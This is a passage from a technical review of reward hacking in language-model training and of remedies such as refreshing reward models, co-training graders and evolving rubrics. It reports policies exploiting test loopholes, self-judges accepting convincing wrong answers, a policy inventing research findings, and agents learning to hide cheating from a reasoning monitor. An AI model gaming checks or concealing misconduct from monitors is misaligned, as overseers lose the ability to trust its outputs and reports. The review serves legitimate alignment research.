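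An experiment with a much larger model comes closer to that test, because it replaced the flawed grader with a correct one. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on an incomplete set of software tests. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counted as equal to any expected answer. During training, the pass rate on the gold tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12, while the pass rate on the flawed tests was 0.86.

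When Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the complete tests partway through training, the model largely stopped cheating. But it could still work out what the flawed tests would accept, and it quickly resumed cheating when they were restored. When the researchers closed only some of the loopholes, the model exploited those that remained. This model recovered, unlike the carried-over policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because it still wrote enough honest solutions to reinforce. But its quick return to cheating suggests that a policy carried through a refresh may exploit the next reward model's flaws sooner than a fresh policy would.

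Restarting removes that learned skill but has drawbacks. The team has to repeat policy training in full every round and loses any real improvement that the labels and reward model don't capture. A new policy may also reach states that earlier ones did not. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained fresh policies on repaired reward functions in several simulated control tasks. The repairs mostly still worked, but in a glucose-monitoring task, performance got worse when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training a new policy for as many steps as the policies used to repair its reward.

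*DeepSeekMath* does almost the opposite. It continues training the old reward model, mixes in only 10% of older data, and carries the policy on from round to round. The results of Wolf and colleagues are evidence against this combination, but mainly when the policy has already exploited a reward model badly. They trained all their policies for a fixed 6,000 steps, whereas a team that stopped each round before the gold score fell would carry over a policy that had exploited the reward model much less. Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart the policy.

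### When the labellers change their minds

The simulated labeller applied the same standard in all four rounds, so a label from round one was still correct in round four. Human preferences can change, and developers can rewrite their labelling guidelines. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose giving older labels less weight to allow for this. Each comparison's contribution to the training loss becomes

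γ^(T − t − 1) × usual loss

where T is the present, t is the time of the label, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest label, from time T − 1, has a weight of 1, and each step back in time multiplies the weight by γ. With γ = 1, all labels count equally. The same rule works for a reward model or for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Son and colleagues call their version of the latter NS-DPO, for non-stationary DPO.

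Suppose labellers compare the same long and short answers once in each of four rounds. They prefer the long answer in the first three rounds and the short answer in the fourth.

| Round | Preferred answer | Weight, γ = 1 | Weight, γ = 0.95 | Weight, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long | 1 | 0.86 | 0.125 |
| 2 | Long | 1 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Long | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Short | 1 | 1 | 1 |
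| Weighted share for the long answer | | 75% | 73% | 47% |

A reward model fitted to these labels with γ = 0.5 would slightly prefer the short answer, as the labellers now do, but with γ = 0.95 it would still clearly prefer the long one. The right value depends on how much time one step represents, and 0.95 is far too close to 1 to track a change within four rounds.

Son and colleagues used 0.95 with 100 time steps. They assigned 10,000 pairs of answers to random steps and labelled the earlier pairs with PairRM and the later ones with ArmoRM, both existing reward models. The switch came at step 51, 66 or 81. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat on these pairs, then tested how often it agreed with ArmoRM on 500 new pairs. The shares below, calculated from the weighting rule, are the influence ArmoRM's labels had on training.

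| Step of the switch | New labels as a share of all labels | New labels as a share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

Without discounting older labels, training followed the old standard whenever those labels were in the majority and the two reward models disagreed on most pairs. NS-DPO, which does discount them, stayed above 50% accuracy in all these conditions and beat the ordinary methods by as much as 20%, with the largest difference when the switch came late. NS-DPO also did better when preferences changed gradually. In a test that shifted from US opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, its accuracy was above 60%, compared with about 55% for the ordinary methods. Adding the date to each prompt instead of discounting made no meaningful difference.

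When preferences didn't change, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO, so discounting older labels seems to have done little harm. That probably depends on having plenty of labels. With γ = 0.95, labels from 100 steps contain about as much statistical information as equally weighted labels from 39 steps, so 10,000 pairs would be equivalent to about 3,900. Wolf and colleagues had only 1,000 pairs a round, and their policies improved substantially with more pairs.

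The test also involved extreme changes, and discounting showed little advantage on this dataset until the two reward models disagreed on more than 70% of pairs. The Qwen and Gemma judge upgrades that Zhang and Yang audited had rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.51. Ignoring ties, these correspond to reversing roughly 20% and 25% of pairs, and some of those reversals were noise. An ordinary upgrade may therefore not justify discounting. The case for discounting is stronger when guidelines change deliberately. When Son and colleagues gradually switched the labels from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, NS-DPO was more than 10% more accurate than DPO.

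### Keep, discount or relabel

Wolf and colleagues recommend keeping all the old data, while Son and colleagues recommend discounting it, but the two recommendations address different changes. When only the policy has changed, the two answers in an old comparison are less typical of what it now writes, but their label is still correct. When the standard has changed, the label may be wrong. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of models that learn from examples in their input, similarly separates a change in who collected the examples from a change in the reward, which can turn a previously excellent example into a misleading one.

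So a team should keep old labels if the standard is constant and discount them if it has changed. Suppose the standard is constant and the labels from round one are the only evidence against a trick that the policy has since abandoned. Keeping four equal-sized rounds at full weight gives that evidence up to 25% of the total weight. Discounting with γ = 0.5 cuts its share to at most 7%, so the trick could return. If the standard has changed, keeping all the labels at full weight trains the policy to satisfy preferences that people no longer hold.

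To find out which situation it is in, a team can mix some old pairs in with the new ones and check whether the labellers reverse more of their earlier choices than ordinary inconsistency would explain.

When the labeller is a judge model, having the new judge relabel every old pair is better than discounting. This keeps the variety of the old answers and discards only the outdated verdicts. Relabelling with people is more expensive, so discounting makes most sense for human labels that the team can't afford to collect again. Discounting is also imprecise, because it reduces the weight of every old label, including those that nobody would change. *PEARL* (2026) addresses cases where only some users' preferences change, and makes forgetting depend on prediction errors. In a simulation where 75% of users gradually reversed their preferences and then settled, it finished 3.6 points ahead of a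 method that never deliberately explores.

Old labels can also be reweighted when only the policy has changed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to old answers that the current policy is likely to write. In the standard form of this technique, an answer that has become four times as probable counts four times as much. Retraining the reward model this way at intervals improved performance on summarisation and chatbot tasks without new labels. However, reweighting can't supply evidence about a trick that no old answer contains, and getting that evidence is the main reason to collect fresh labels.

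### A larger policy and a flaw in the starting point

Wolf and colleagues used small models, and the same gold model supplied both the labels and the gold score. Any loophole in the gold model would therefore have passed into the refreshed reward models without lowering the gold score. This is a realistic worry, because refusals exploited the gold judge in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Human labellers also make inconsistent choices. Coste and colleagues imitated this by reversing 25% of the labels, but the labels in the four-round experiment came directly from the gold model.

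Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, come closest to repeating the procedure at a larger scale. Their policy had 7 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as Wolf and colleagues' policy, and they ran five rounds with GPT-4.1 as the labeller. To test whether retraining could remove a flaw, they used the configuration that had worked best for Wolf and colleagues, keeping all the labels and restarting from the original policy each round. They did not compare it with the alternatives, so we can't tell from their experiment whether it is still the best at this scale.

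The researchers introduced the flaw deliberately. When a prompt contained the phrase "can you", the original policy tended to write either a good answer that mentioned the word "AI" or a poor one that didn't. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in 41% of the first round's training pairs, the preferred answer contained the word and the rejected one didn't, and the reward model learned to favour it. Training raised the share of answers with the word from 19% to nearly 100%.

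Refreshing did not prevent this in the second or third round. The word spread more slowly in the fourth, and the refreshed reward model did not substantially suppress it until the fifth. The delay occurred because, by the second round, the policy that supplied the new answers used the word almost every time, so both answers in most new pairs contained it. Those pairs could dilute the misleading ones but could not show that the word was irrelevant.

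If every added pair had been of this kind, the share of misleading pairs would have fallen from 41% to about 14% by round five. Dilution may not be the whole explanation, because in a separate test, 5% misleading pairs was enough to make the word spread when a reward model picked the best of several answers. The improvement in round five also came with a slower rise in the policy's win rate against the original, as judged by GPT-4.1.

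Even a better reward model would not have fully solved the problem. Hahm and colleagues picked the best of up to 16 answers using four independent reward models, all of which preferred answers without the word when the content was similar. The word still became more common, because the good answers contained it. Here the flaw was in the original policy, so restarting from that policy brought it back every round. A more direct remedy would be to add pairs from another source that include good answers without the word, and to train the policy on such answers before reinforcement learning begins.

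## Updating the grader's weights during the run

When a team refreshes its reward model in rounds, the policy trains against each version for a long time (6,000 steps in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues). Co-training cuts that to one or a few steps. People can't label answers at that pace, so the grader needs an automatic source of corrections. This can be an answer key, a collection of good answers or the model's own grades, and the results become less trustworthy in roughly that order.

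### Corrections from an answer key

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model even though every problem has a known answer, because the programs that compare answers make mistakes. One such program, Math-Verify, extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the reference answer. In the paper's tests, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, but it rejected 37% of the correct solutions, often because they presented the answer in an unusual format. The reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the problem, the reference answer and the solution. It classified 89.4% of a benchmark's solutions correctly, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify.

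Each training step makes two updates:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. The system picks one solution that Math-Verify accepts, and a second language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. If Math-Verify accepts the rewrite too, the second model tries again. VerifyRM then trains to score the original above the rewrite.

The second update minimises

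loss = −log σ(score of the original − score of the rewrite)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If the rewrite scores 1 point higher than the original, the loss is 1.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 0.31, and at 4 points lower it is only 0.02. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that VerifyRM ranks wrongly or can barely tell apart.

Hong and colleagues compared this with two simpler rewards, Math-Verify alone and a frozen VerifyRM. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

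| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B policy | Llama-3.2-1B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Co-trained VerifyRM | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper prints 38.9% for the frozen Qwen run, but its five benchmark scores average 29.2%.)

With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy on MATH500, one of the five benchmarks, fell abruptly around step 120, from about 58% to below 52%, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. Its final accuracy was 29.7%, so the decline evidently continued. With co-training, the reward stayed around 0.5, and the policy finished at 58.05% on MATH500.

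It isn't obvious why the second update closes loopholes. VerifyRM's negative examples are all corrupted versions of good solutions, so it never trains on the policy's own bad solutions, including the ones that exploit it. One plausible explanation is that a good solution and its corrupted version look much alike, so VerifyRM can separate them only by checking the answer against the reference. Training on pairs written in the policy's latest style may stop VerifyRM from rewarding the style itself. If so, training on such pairs before the run might provide some of the same benefit, but the experiment did not test this.

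The update also needs at least one correct solution. If Math-Verify rejects all 16 solutions, the system skips the problem. A policy that already cheats on every attempt would therefore supply no pairs, which suggests the method can prevent hacking but not reverse it.

Constant updates could have damaged VerifyRM, so Hong and colleagues tracked its accuracy on the same benchmark during training. It stayed near 89.7%, fluctuating by less than half a point. This is good evidence that VerifyRM didn't get worse at grading ordinary solutions, but it isn't good evidence that co-training closed the loopholes, because the frozen VerifyRM would have kept its 89.4% on that benchmark even while the policy was exploiting it. The policy's accuracy on problems with known answers is the evidence that co-training closed them.

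The gain over Math-Verify alone is only 0.54 percentage points for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama. The results have no error bars, and a different random seed could easily produce differences of this size. When Hong and colleagues reduced VerifyRM's scores to yes or no, like Math-Verify's, the gain for Qwen shrank to 0.38 points. Co-training kept the reward model from ruining the policy, but it barely improved on Math-Verify, which supplied the reward model's corrections.

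This dependence on an answer key makes the result hard to extend to tasks without one. The key is part of VerifyRM's input, determines which solutions count as correct, and helps confirm that the rewrites are wrong. Hong and colleagues list the dependence as a limitation, though they expect the method to work wherever partial checks exist. Essays and medical advice have no equivalent of Math-Verify. If the system picked a flattering but poor answer as its positive example, the update would train the reward model to score flattery higher.

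### Corrections from reference answers

Tasks without an answer key often have good example answers. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) used such examples to train a judge alongside the policy, a method they call Reinforced Adversarial Learning. Given a prompt and one answer, the judge estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference examples rather than the policy. That probability is the policy's reward. The policy reasons before answering, but the judge receives only the final answer. An answer in the wrong format gets zero reward.

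A perfect judge, trained on equal numbers of reference and policy answers, would give an answer the score

share of references / (share of references + share of policy answers)

where each share is how often that answer appears for the prompt. Suppose the references always give the correct product of two numbers and the policy gives it 20% of the time. The correct product scores 1 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.83, and a wrong one scores 0. Once the policy is always right, the correct product scores 0.5 and the judge can only guess where an answer came from. A wrong product would still score 0, however, so the reward still favours the right answer. This fits what Bou and colleagues observed on multiplication, where the judge's accuracy fell towards 50% while its scores continued to track how close the answers were.

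A judge that learns too fast will give every answer from the policy a score close to zero. To prevent this, Bou and colleagues paused the judge's updates when its recent accuracy exceeded 90% for multiplication, or 75% for the other tasks that used this rule. They also limited the number of consecutive skipped updates to keep the judge from falling too far behind.

They first tested the method on three tasks with exact checkers, which they kept out of the judge-only training. The policy had to multiply four-digit numbers, write code that combined given numbers to reach a target, and work out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a text notation for its structure. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

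| Task and policy size | Checker as reward | Judge the same size as the policy | Largest judge | Direct imitation of the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6B | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.949 (4B) | 0.005 |
| Number puzzle in code, 1.7B | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.878 (32B) | 0.449 |
| Chemical formula, 8B | 0.679 | 0.773 | 0.816 (32B) | 0.945 |

Larger judges did better on every task. On the number puzzle, the smaller judges' policies levelled off or got worse, while the policy trained with the 32B judge, a model almost 19 times its size, overtook the checker's by 4,000 steps. Longer training also helped on multiplication, where the 1.7B and 4B judges' policies nearly matched the checker's after 2,000 steps and closed the remaining gap by 3,000.

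A judge can do better than the checker it is meant to imitate, partly because a strict checker gives GRPO no signal when every answer in a group is wrong, while the judge can still score a near miss above a wild guess. In the chemistry task, Bou and colleagues found that many more groups produced a usable signal with the judge.

The advantage over the checker is less certain than it looks in the table. For multiplication and the number puzzle, the 95% intervals overlap. The judge-trained policies also trained for longer, and each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the held-out problems, which a team without a checker couldn't select that way. On the chemistry task, directly imitating the references beat every form of reinforcement learning, so co-training was unnecessary there.

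Training on the number puzzle also relied on more outside help than the method's name implies. GPT-5.5 wrote the reference solutions, and a program removed the invalid ones. The judge's prompt defined a valid solution. The policy rarely cheated by editing the test file, but the prompt also told the judge whether it had.

### A frozen judge and a co-trained judge on open-ended text

Bou and colleagues studied scientific writing as a task with no checker. They asked an 8B policy for a plausible research abstract without naming a field, although all 5,000 reference abstracts were biomedical. In one run, a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, tried to pick the real abstract from a pair of one real and one generated abstract. It was told that the real abstracts were biomedical. In the other run, the policy trained with a 14B judge that learned from the reference abstracts.

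The policy's reward from the frozen judge rose steadily, but by the end, 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. They described essentially the same study in different words. The policy also never learned to write mainly about biomedicine. With the co-trained judge, nearly all abstracts became biomedical. Their variety dipped at first, then returned to about its original level.

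The formula for a perfect judge suggests a reason. The frozen judge had no information about how often the policy wrote about oysters, but a co-trained judge learns how often each topic appears in the policy's abstracts and in the references. If oysters made up 98% of the policy's abstracts and 0.1% of the references, a perfect judge would score an oyster abstract at about 0.001. Overusing any topic therefore lowers the reward for it once the judge has learned its new frequency.

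This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the two judges were also different models. The frozen one gave yes-or-no rewards based on pairs, while the other gave probabilities for single abstracts. A better comparison would have used a frozen copy of the 14B judge, taken after some training on the references.

The co-trained run also shows the instability that critics of a moving reward expect. The policy's reward and the judge's accuracy followed a sawtooth pattern. The reward rose when the policy found a feature that the judge wrongly rewarded, and fell when the judge learned to recognise it.

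Bou and colleagues examined this more closely in their hardest task, writing abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from the title alone. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. They added two stabilisers. The judge trained on a random selection of the policy's past answers as well as its latest ones, and a second, slower-moving copy of the judge supplied the reward:

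new reward weights = (1 − τ) × old reward weights + τ × latest judge weights

With τ = 0.1, if a judge weight jumped from 0 to 1 and stayed there, the matching weight in the reward copy would reach only 0.1 after one update and 0.27 after three. A sudden change in the judge therefore affects the policy's rewards gradually.

Bou and colleagues evaluated the results by showing five language models and a group of biomedical researchers a real abstract and a generated one for the same title, and asking which was generated. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they picked the real one. Random guessing would give 50%.

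| Source of the generated abstract | Language models fooled | Human experts fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Policy after co-training | 35% | 55% |
| Same model before training | At most 4% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |

The commercial models had not trained on these abstracts, so they aren't the fairest comparison. A model that learned to imitate the same references fooled the language models only 4% of the time, which makes the co-trained policy's 35% impressive. The evidence from human experts is weaker, because the difference between 44% and 55% could be due to chance if the 44% is about as uncertain as the 55% (plus or minus 9 points).

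Performance fluctuated, but the policy repeatedly recovered and reached higher fooling rates than the commercial models at several checkpoints. The judge's accuracy on current answers also fell and recovered, while its accuracy on past answers stayed high. Because the judge still recognised old tricks, the policy would have gained little reward by returning to them. In the two-number spiral, by contrast, the grader ends up rewarding what it previously penalised.

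The references probably helped too. They made up at least half of every batch the judge trained on, and the policy could not influence them, so they resemble the outside data that steadies retraining in Lee and Zrnic's theory. Bou and colleagues introduced the past answers and the slower-moving judge together, so the grant experiment can't separate their effects. They also say that stability still needs improvement. Stopping at an arbitrary step might produce a much worse policy than stopping a little earlier or later.

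### When the model is its own judge

The references keep the judge from drifting with the policy. Self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, has no such constraint. A language model writes several answers to each prompt, then scores them using a judging prompt. DPO trains the model on pairs of these answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. The updated model then writes and judges the next round of answers.

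The same weights write the responses and grade them, so every update to the policy also changes the grader. Yuan and colleagues hoped that the model would become a better judge as it became a better writer. But the training loop provides no feedback on judging mistakes, so any improvement in judging is a side effect.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested self-judging on school mathematics. In each round, a 4B Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou used an answer key only to measure accuracy.

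After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers on the full test set, up from 72%. Actual accuracy was 21% before training and 20% after. In a longer experiment, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% over five rounds, with no statistically clear change in accuracy.

The acceptance rate has two parts:

acceptance rate = accuracy × share of correct answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted

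Before training, 20.9% of the answers were correct. The judge accepted 96.4% of the correct answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones, or 71.6% of all answers, so most of the answers it accepted were wrong. In the run that Zhou describes in most detail, self-judging then raised the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted from 65% to 91%.

The share of wrong answers accepted can rise without the judge becoming more lenient, and here the answers had become more convincing. When Zhou used a frozen copy of the original judge on a smaller set of 128 problems, the share still rose from 65% to 89%. Models from other families also accepted more of the wrong answers written after training than of those written before it. Llama-3.1-8B went from 48% to 57%, and Gemma-3-12B from 76% to 92%. The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, so greater length doesn't explain the change.

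Zhou also ran the same procedure with the answer key as the reward. The gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. The inflation therefore came from the self-judge, not from DPO or the training problems.

However, the gap was very large because Zhou artificially kept the model's accuracy near 20% by preventing it from reasoning at length before answering. Under the acceptance formula, the gap can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy, because only wrong answers can be wrongly accepted. On a different set of problems, where the model could reason, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was only 9 points. The danger is greatest on problems the policy usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where developers most want it to improve.

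Low accuracy didn't always lead to hacking. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using five random seeds. The acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, without a significant change in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two.

### Win rates over several rounds

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers usually measure progress by having another model compare answers. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of self-rewarding training on Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

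| Round | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

The ordinary win rate rose in every round, but the length-controlled rate fell after the first round. By the end, the answers were 85% longer than at the start, and most of the apparent progress had come from length. The pattern was similar with a weaker starting model, whose length-controlled rate rose from 10.7% to 12.6% and then fell back to 10.7%.

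Zhou and colleagues blame unreliable judging. A model trained with DPO also scores each answer implicitly, and researchers can calculate that score from how much training has raised the answer's probability. The ranking implied by these scores disagreed with the model's explicit verdict on about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance. On a benchmark of pairs with known preferences, the explicit verdicts were right about 50% of the time for the weaker model and 60% for the stronger one.

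The remedy is to train the two opinions to agree and to use only the pairs on which they agree. With this change, the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct rose to 28.8%, 34.8% and 35.0% over the three rounds. The method also penalizes length, but removing this penalty from the last round lowered the weaker model's win rate only from 24.9% to 23.4%. Verdicts were also more accurate on the benchmark when both opinions agreed. However, both opinions come from the same weights, so they can share an error that this filter won't catch.

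### What the convergence guarantee covers

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that a form of self-rewarding training converges. In their version, an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it, so the model doesn't judge anything.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right answer 0.4. With a KL coefficient of 1, the best policy under the usual penalised objective has probabilities proportional to the squares of the old ones. The wrong answer's probability rises to 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three, as training converges on it.

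The guarantee counts this as success, because it concerns the model's confidence in its own favourite answer. It limits the share of prompts on which the favourite still has a probability of 1 − δ or less after T rounds:

share of prompts ≲ 1 / (γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

The symbol ≲ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and n is the number of training examples per round. κ₀ measures the starting model's uncertainty as the average of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely answer. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with T, so this initial uncertainty eventually stops mattering. The formula doesn't include any measure of whether the model's answers are correct.

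Fu and colleagues assume that the other two symbols, c and γ, are positive. c is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. They also assume that the model can represent the ideal updated policy, which theorists call realizability.

For long answers, c can be so small that the guarantee means little. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.000027. The first part of the bound, 1/√(nc), then falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 38,000, and small values of γ and δ raise that number further. By comparison, Zhou and colleagues used 4,000 prompts per round.

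Fu and colleagues say their theory fits experiments in which performance improves quickly and then levels off, and cite Zhou and colleagues as an example. The modified method follows that pattern, but the length-controlled win rate of ordinary self-rewarding fell after the first round.

### Could both models settle on a hidden trick?

Co-training might also replace obvious hacking with hacking that is harder to see. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a grader compresses many qualities into one score, so it will always give some bad answers the same score as good ones. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one can both get full marks. On this view, updating the grader often leaves it and the model it trains with a shared blind spot. The scores would then look normal because nothing in training would push either model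 to change.

The survey's most direct evidence is an experiment by Baker and colleagues on coding agents. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning was good at detecting cheating, but when its verdict became part of the training signal, some agents learned to keep cheating without mentioning it in their reasoning. The experiment shows that penalising visible signs of cheating can teach a policy to hide them. It doesn't show what co-training would do because, as the survey describes it, nobody retrained the monitor as the policy adapted.

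Using several graders doesn't necessarily remove a shared blind spot either. In one of Zhou's experiments, an answer counted as correct only if judges from three model families all accepted it. Training against this stricter reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which wasn't used in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

The best evidence against the worry that the judge and policy will settle on a shared trick comes from tasks with checkers. If this had happened in the experiments by Bou and colleagues, the judge would have accepted wrong products and formulas, and held-out accuracy would have revealed the problem. With large judges, accuracy matched or exceeded that of training on the checker itself. Bou and colleagues argue that the judge first relies on superficial differences between the policy's answers and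 the references, such as length and format. Once the policy matches the references in these features, the judge has to rely on deeper differences.

That process seems to stop at the limit of what the judge can detect. On the number puzzle, the policy scored 0.718 with the 1.7B judge and 0.878 with the 32B judge. Much of the difference probably comes from errors that the smaller judge couldn't detect, the kind of blind spot the survey describes. A number or a formula leaves little room for hidden tricks, so success on these tasks doesn't guarantee success on long texts.

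A second approach is to make the grader produce its own answer before it grades the policy's. When Zhou told the judge to recompute each solution and reject it if uncertain, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. Zhou then used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. Across three seeds, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented the hacking, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

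This precaution works only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou's judge could reason at length and was right 93% of the time, while the policy it graded was not allowed to reason. On programming problems, the precaution slightly increased the inflation for a 1.7B judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The precaution also requires answers that a program can compare exactly, which rules out most writing tasks.

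The objection is therefore hardest to answer for the grant abstracts. During training, the policy's abstracts began to describe preliminary findings and build hypotheses on them. The policy was given only a title, so it must have invented those findings. Real abstracts contain such findings, so inventing them made the policy's abstracts look more like the references. A judge that reads only the title and the abstract can't check whether the research took place. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the policy and the judge. The judge could then penalise an abstract that contradicts them, but only if it detects the contradiction.

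## Changing the rubric while the policy trains

Co-training changes the grader's weights, but a judge that works from a rubric can keep its weights frozen while a person or another model rewrites the criteria. Engineers can read a new criterion and see what it rewards, which is hard to do with a weight update.

### How a rubric runs out of signal

Suppose a rubric for the question "What should I do about a sprained ankle?" has five equally weighted criteria. The policy writes four answers early in training and four later.

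| The answer tells the reader to | Early answers that meet it | Later answers that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Rest the ankle | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Put ice on it | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Raise it | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wrap it in a bandage | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| See a doctor if it can't bear weight | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The early answers meet one, two, three and four criteria, so they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and GRPO can favour the better ones. The later answers all score 1.0, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The later answers may still differ in quality. One might explain how to tell a sprain from a fracture while another gets this wrong, but no criterion covers it. Criteria can also be too hard to be useful. None of the early answers met the one about seeing a doctor, so it didn't separate them.

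Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often all the responses in a group receive identical scores. They reproduced EvoLM, an earlier method in which one model is both policy and rubric writer, training for 50 steps in each role in turn. On 100 test prompts, the share of groups with identical scores stayed between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. The rubrics were changing throughout, so changing them does not by itself prevent saturation.

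In RACE, all answers received the same score in 24.5% of about 32,000 groups. That score was at least 0.8 in 95.5% of those groups, so when the rubrics failed to separate answers, they were almost always too easy.

RACE leaves a group of answers out of policy training if the standard deviation of its scores is very small or most pairs of answers tie. This also removes groups with nearly identical scores, whose small differences GRPO would magnify. When Chen and colleagues put these groups back, the policy's average score on eight benchmarks fell from 73.0 to 70.8, the largest drop in their ablations.

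Answers can get equal scores because the rubric misses their differences or because the answers are alike. RACE distinguishes the two cases by comparing the answers' wording and embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). It discards the group if the answers are similar, and otherwise saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to train the rubric writer.

### What makes a new criterion useful

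A new criterion restores the signal only if some of the policy's current answers meet it and others don't. The simplest way to find one is to read those answers first. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that searches the web and writes research reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses search results to write criteria for each question, which stay in the rubric throughout training. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's latest reports on the question and their sources, and can propose up to five more criteria. Some reward a strength that the rubric misses, while others penalise a fault. GPT-4.1-mini scores the reports on each criterion. The system then deletes any added criterion on which all the reports score the same, and keeps a limited number of those whose scores vary most.

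An evolving rubric can penalize faults that few people would think to forbid in advance. In a case study, Shao and colleagues trained a policy on a single question, which asked for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation, a technique that gives a language model search results to work from. Some of the reports unexpectedly contained Python code. The evolving rubric acquired a penalty for irrelevant code, and code became less common than in a run with a static rubric. The static rubric, unlike the evolving one, was written without search results, but that difference seems unlikely to explain the penalty for code.

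*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trains the rubric writer to produce criteria that separate answers. If a share p of the answers meets a yes-or-no criterion, the rubric writer earns

separation = p × (1 − p)

averaged over the criteria according to their weights. For the early ankle answers, raising the ankle earns 0.25, ice and the bandage earn 0.19 each, and the other two criteria earn nothing.

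The paper points out that this reward does not depend on which answers are better. Turning every yes into a no leaves p × (1 − p) unchanged but reverses the ranking. A criterion that favours answers without a bandage would earn as much as one that favours answers with one. So would a criterion about an irrelevant feature that half the answers share.

To reward rubrics that score better answers higher, DynamicRubric uses lists of seven answers whose order of quality is already known. The rubric writer is given only the policy's answers, but the judge also applies the resulting rubric to a ranked list, and the rubric writer gets a higher reward when the scores follow the known order. With both rewards, the rubrics picked the best answer 58.1% of the time on average across six benchmarks. Accuracy was 56.9% without the ranked lists and 52.7% without the separation reward. The ranked lists added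 only 1.2 points, but these benchmarks use existing answers. A superficial criterion would do more damage in training, where the policy can learn to exploit it.

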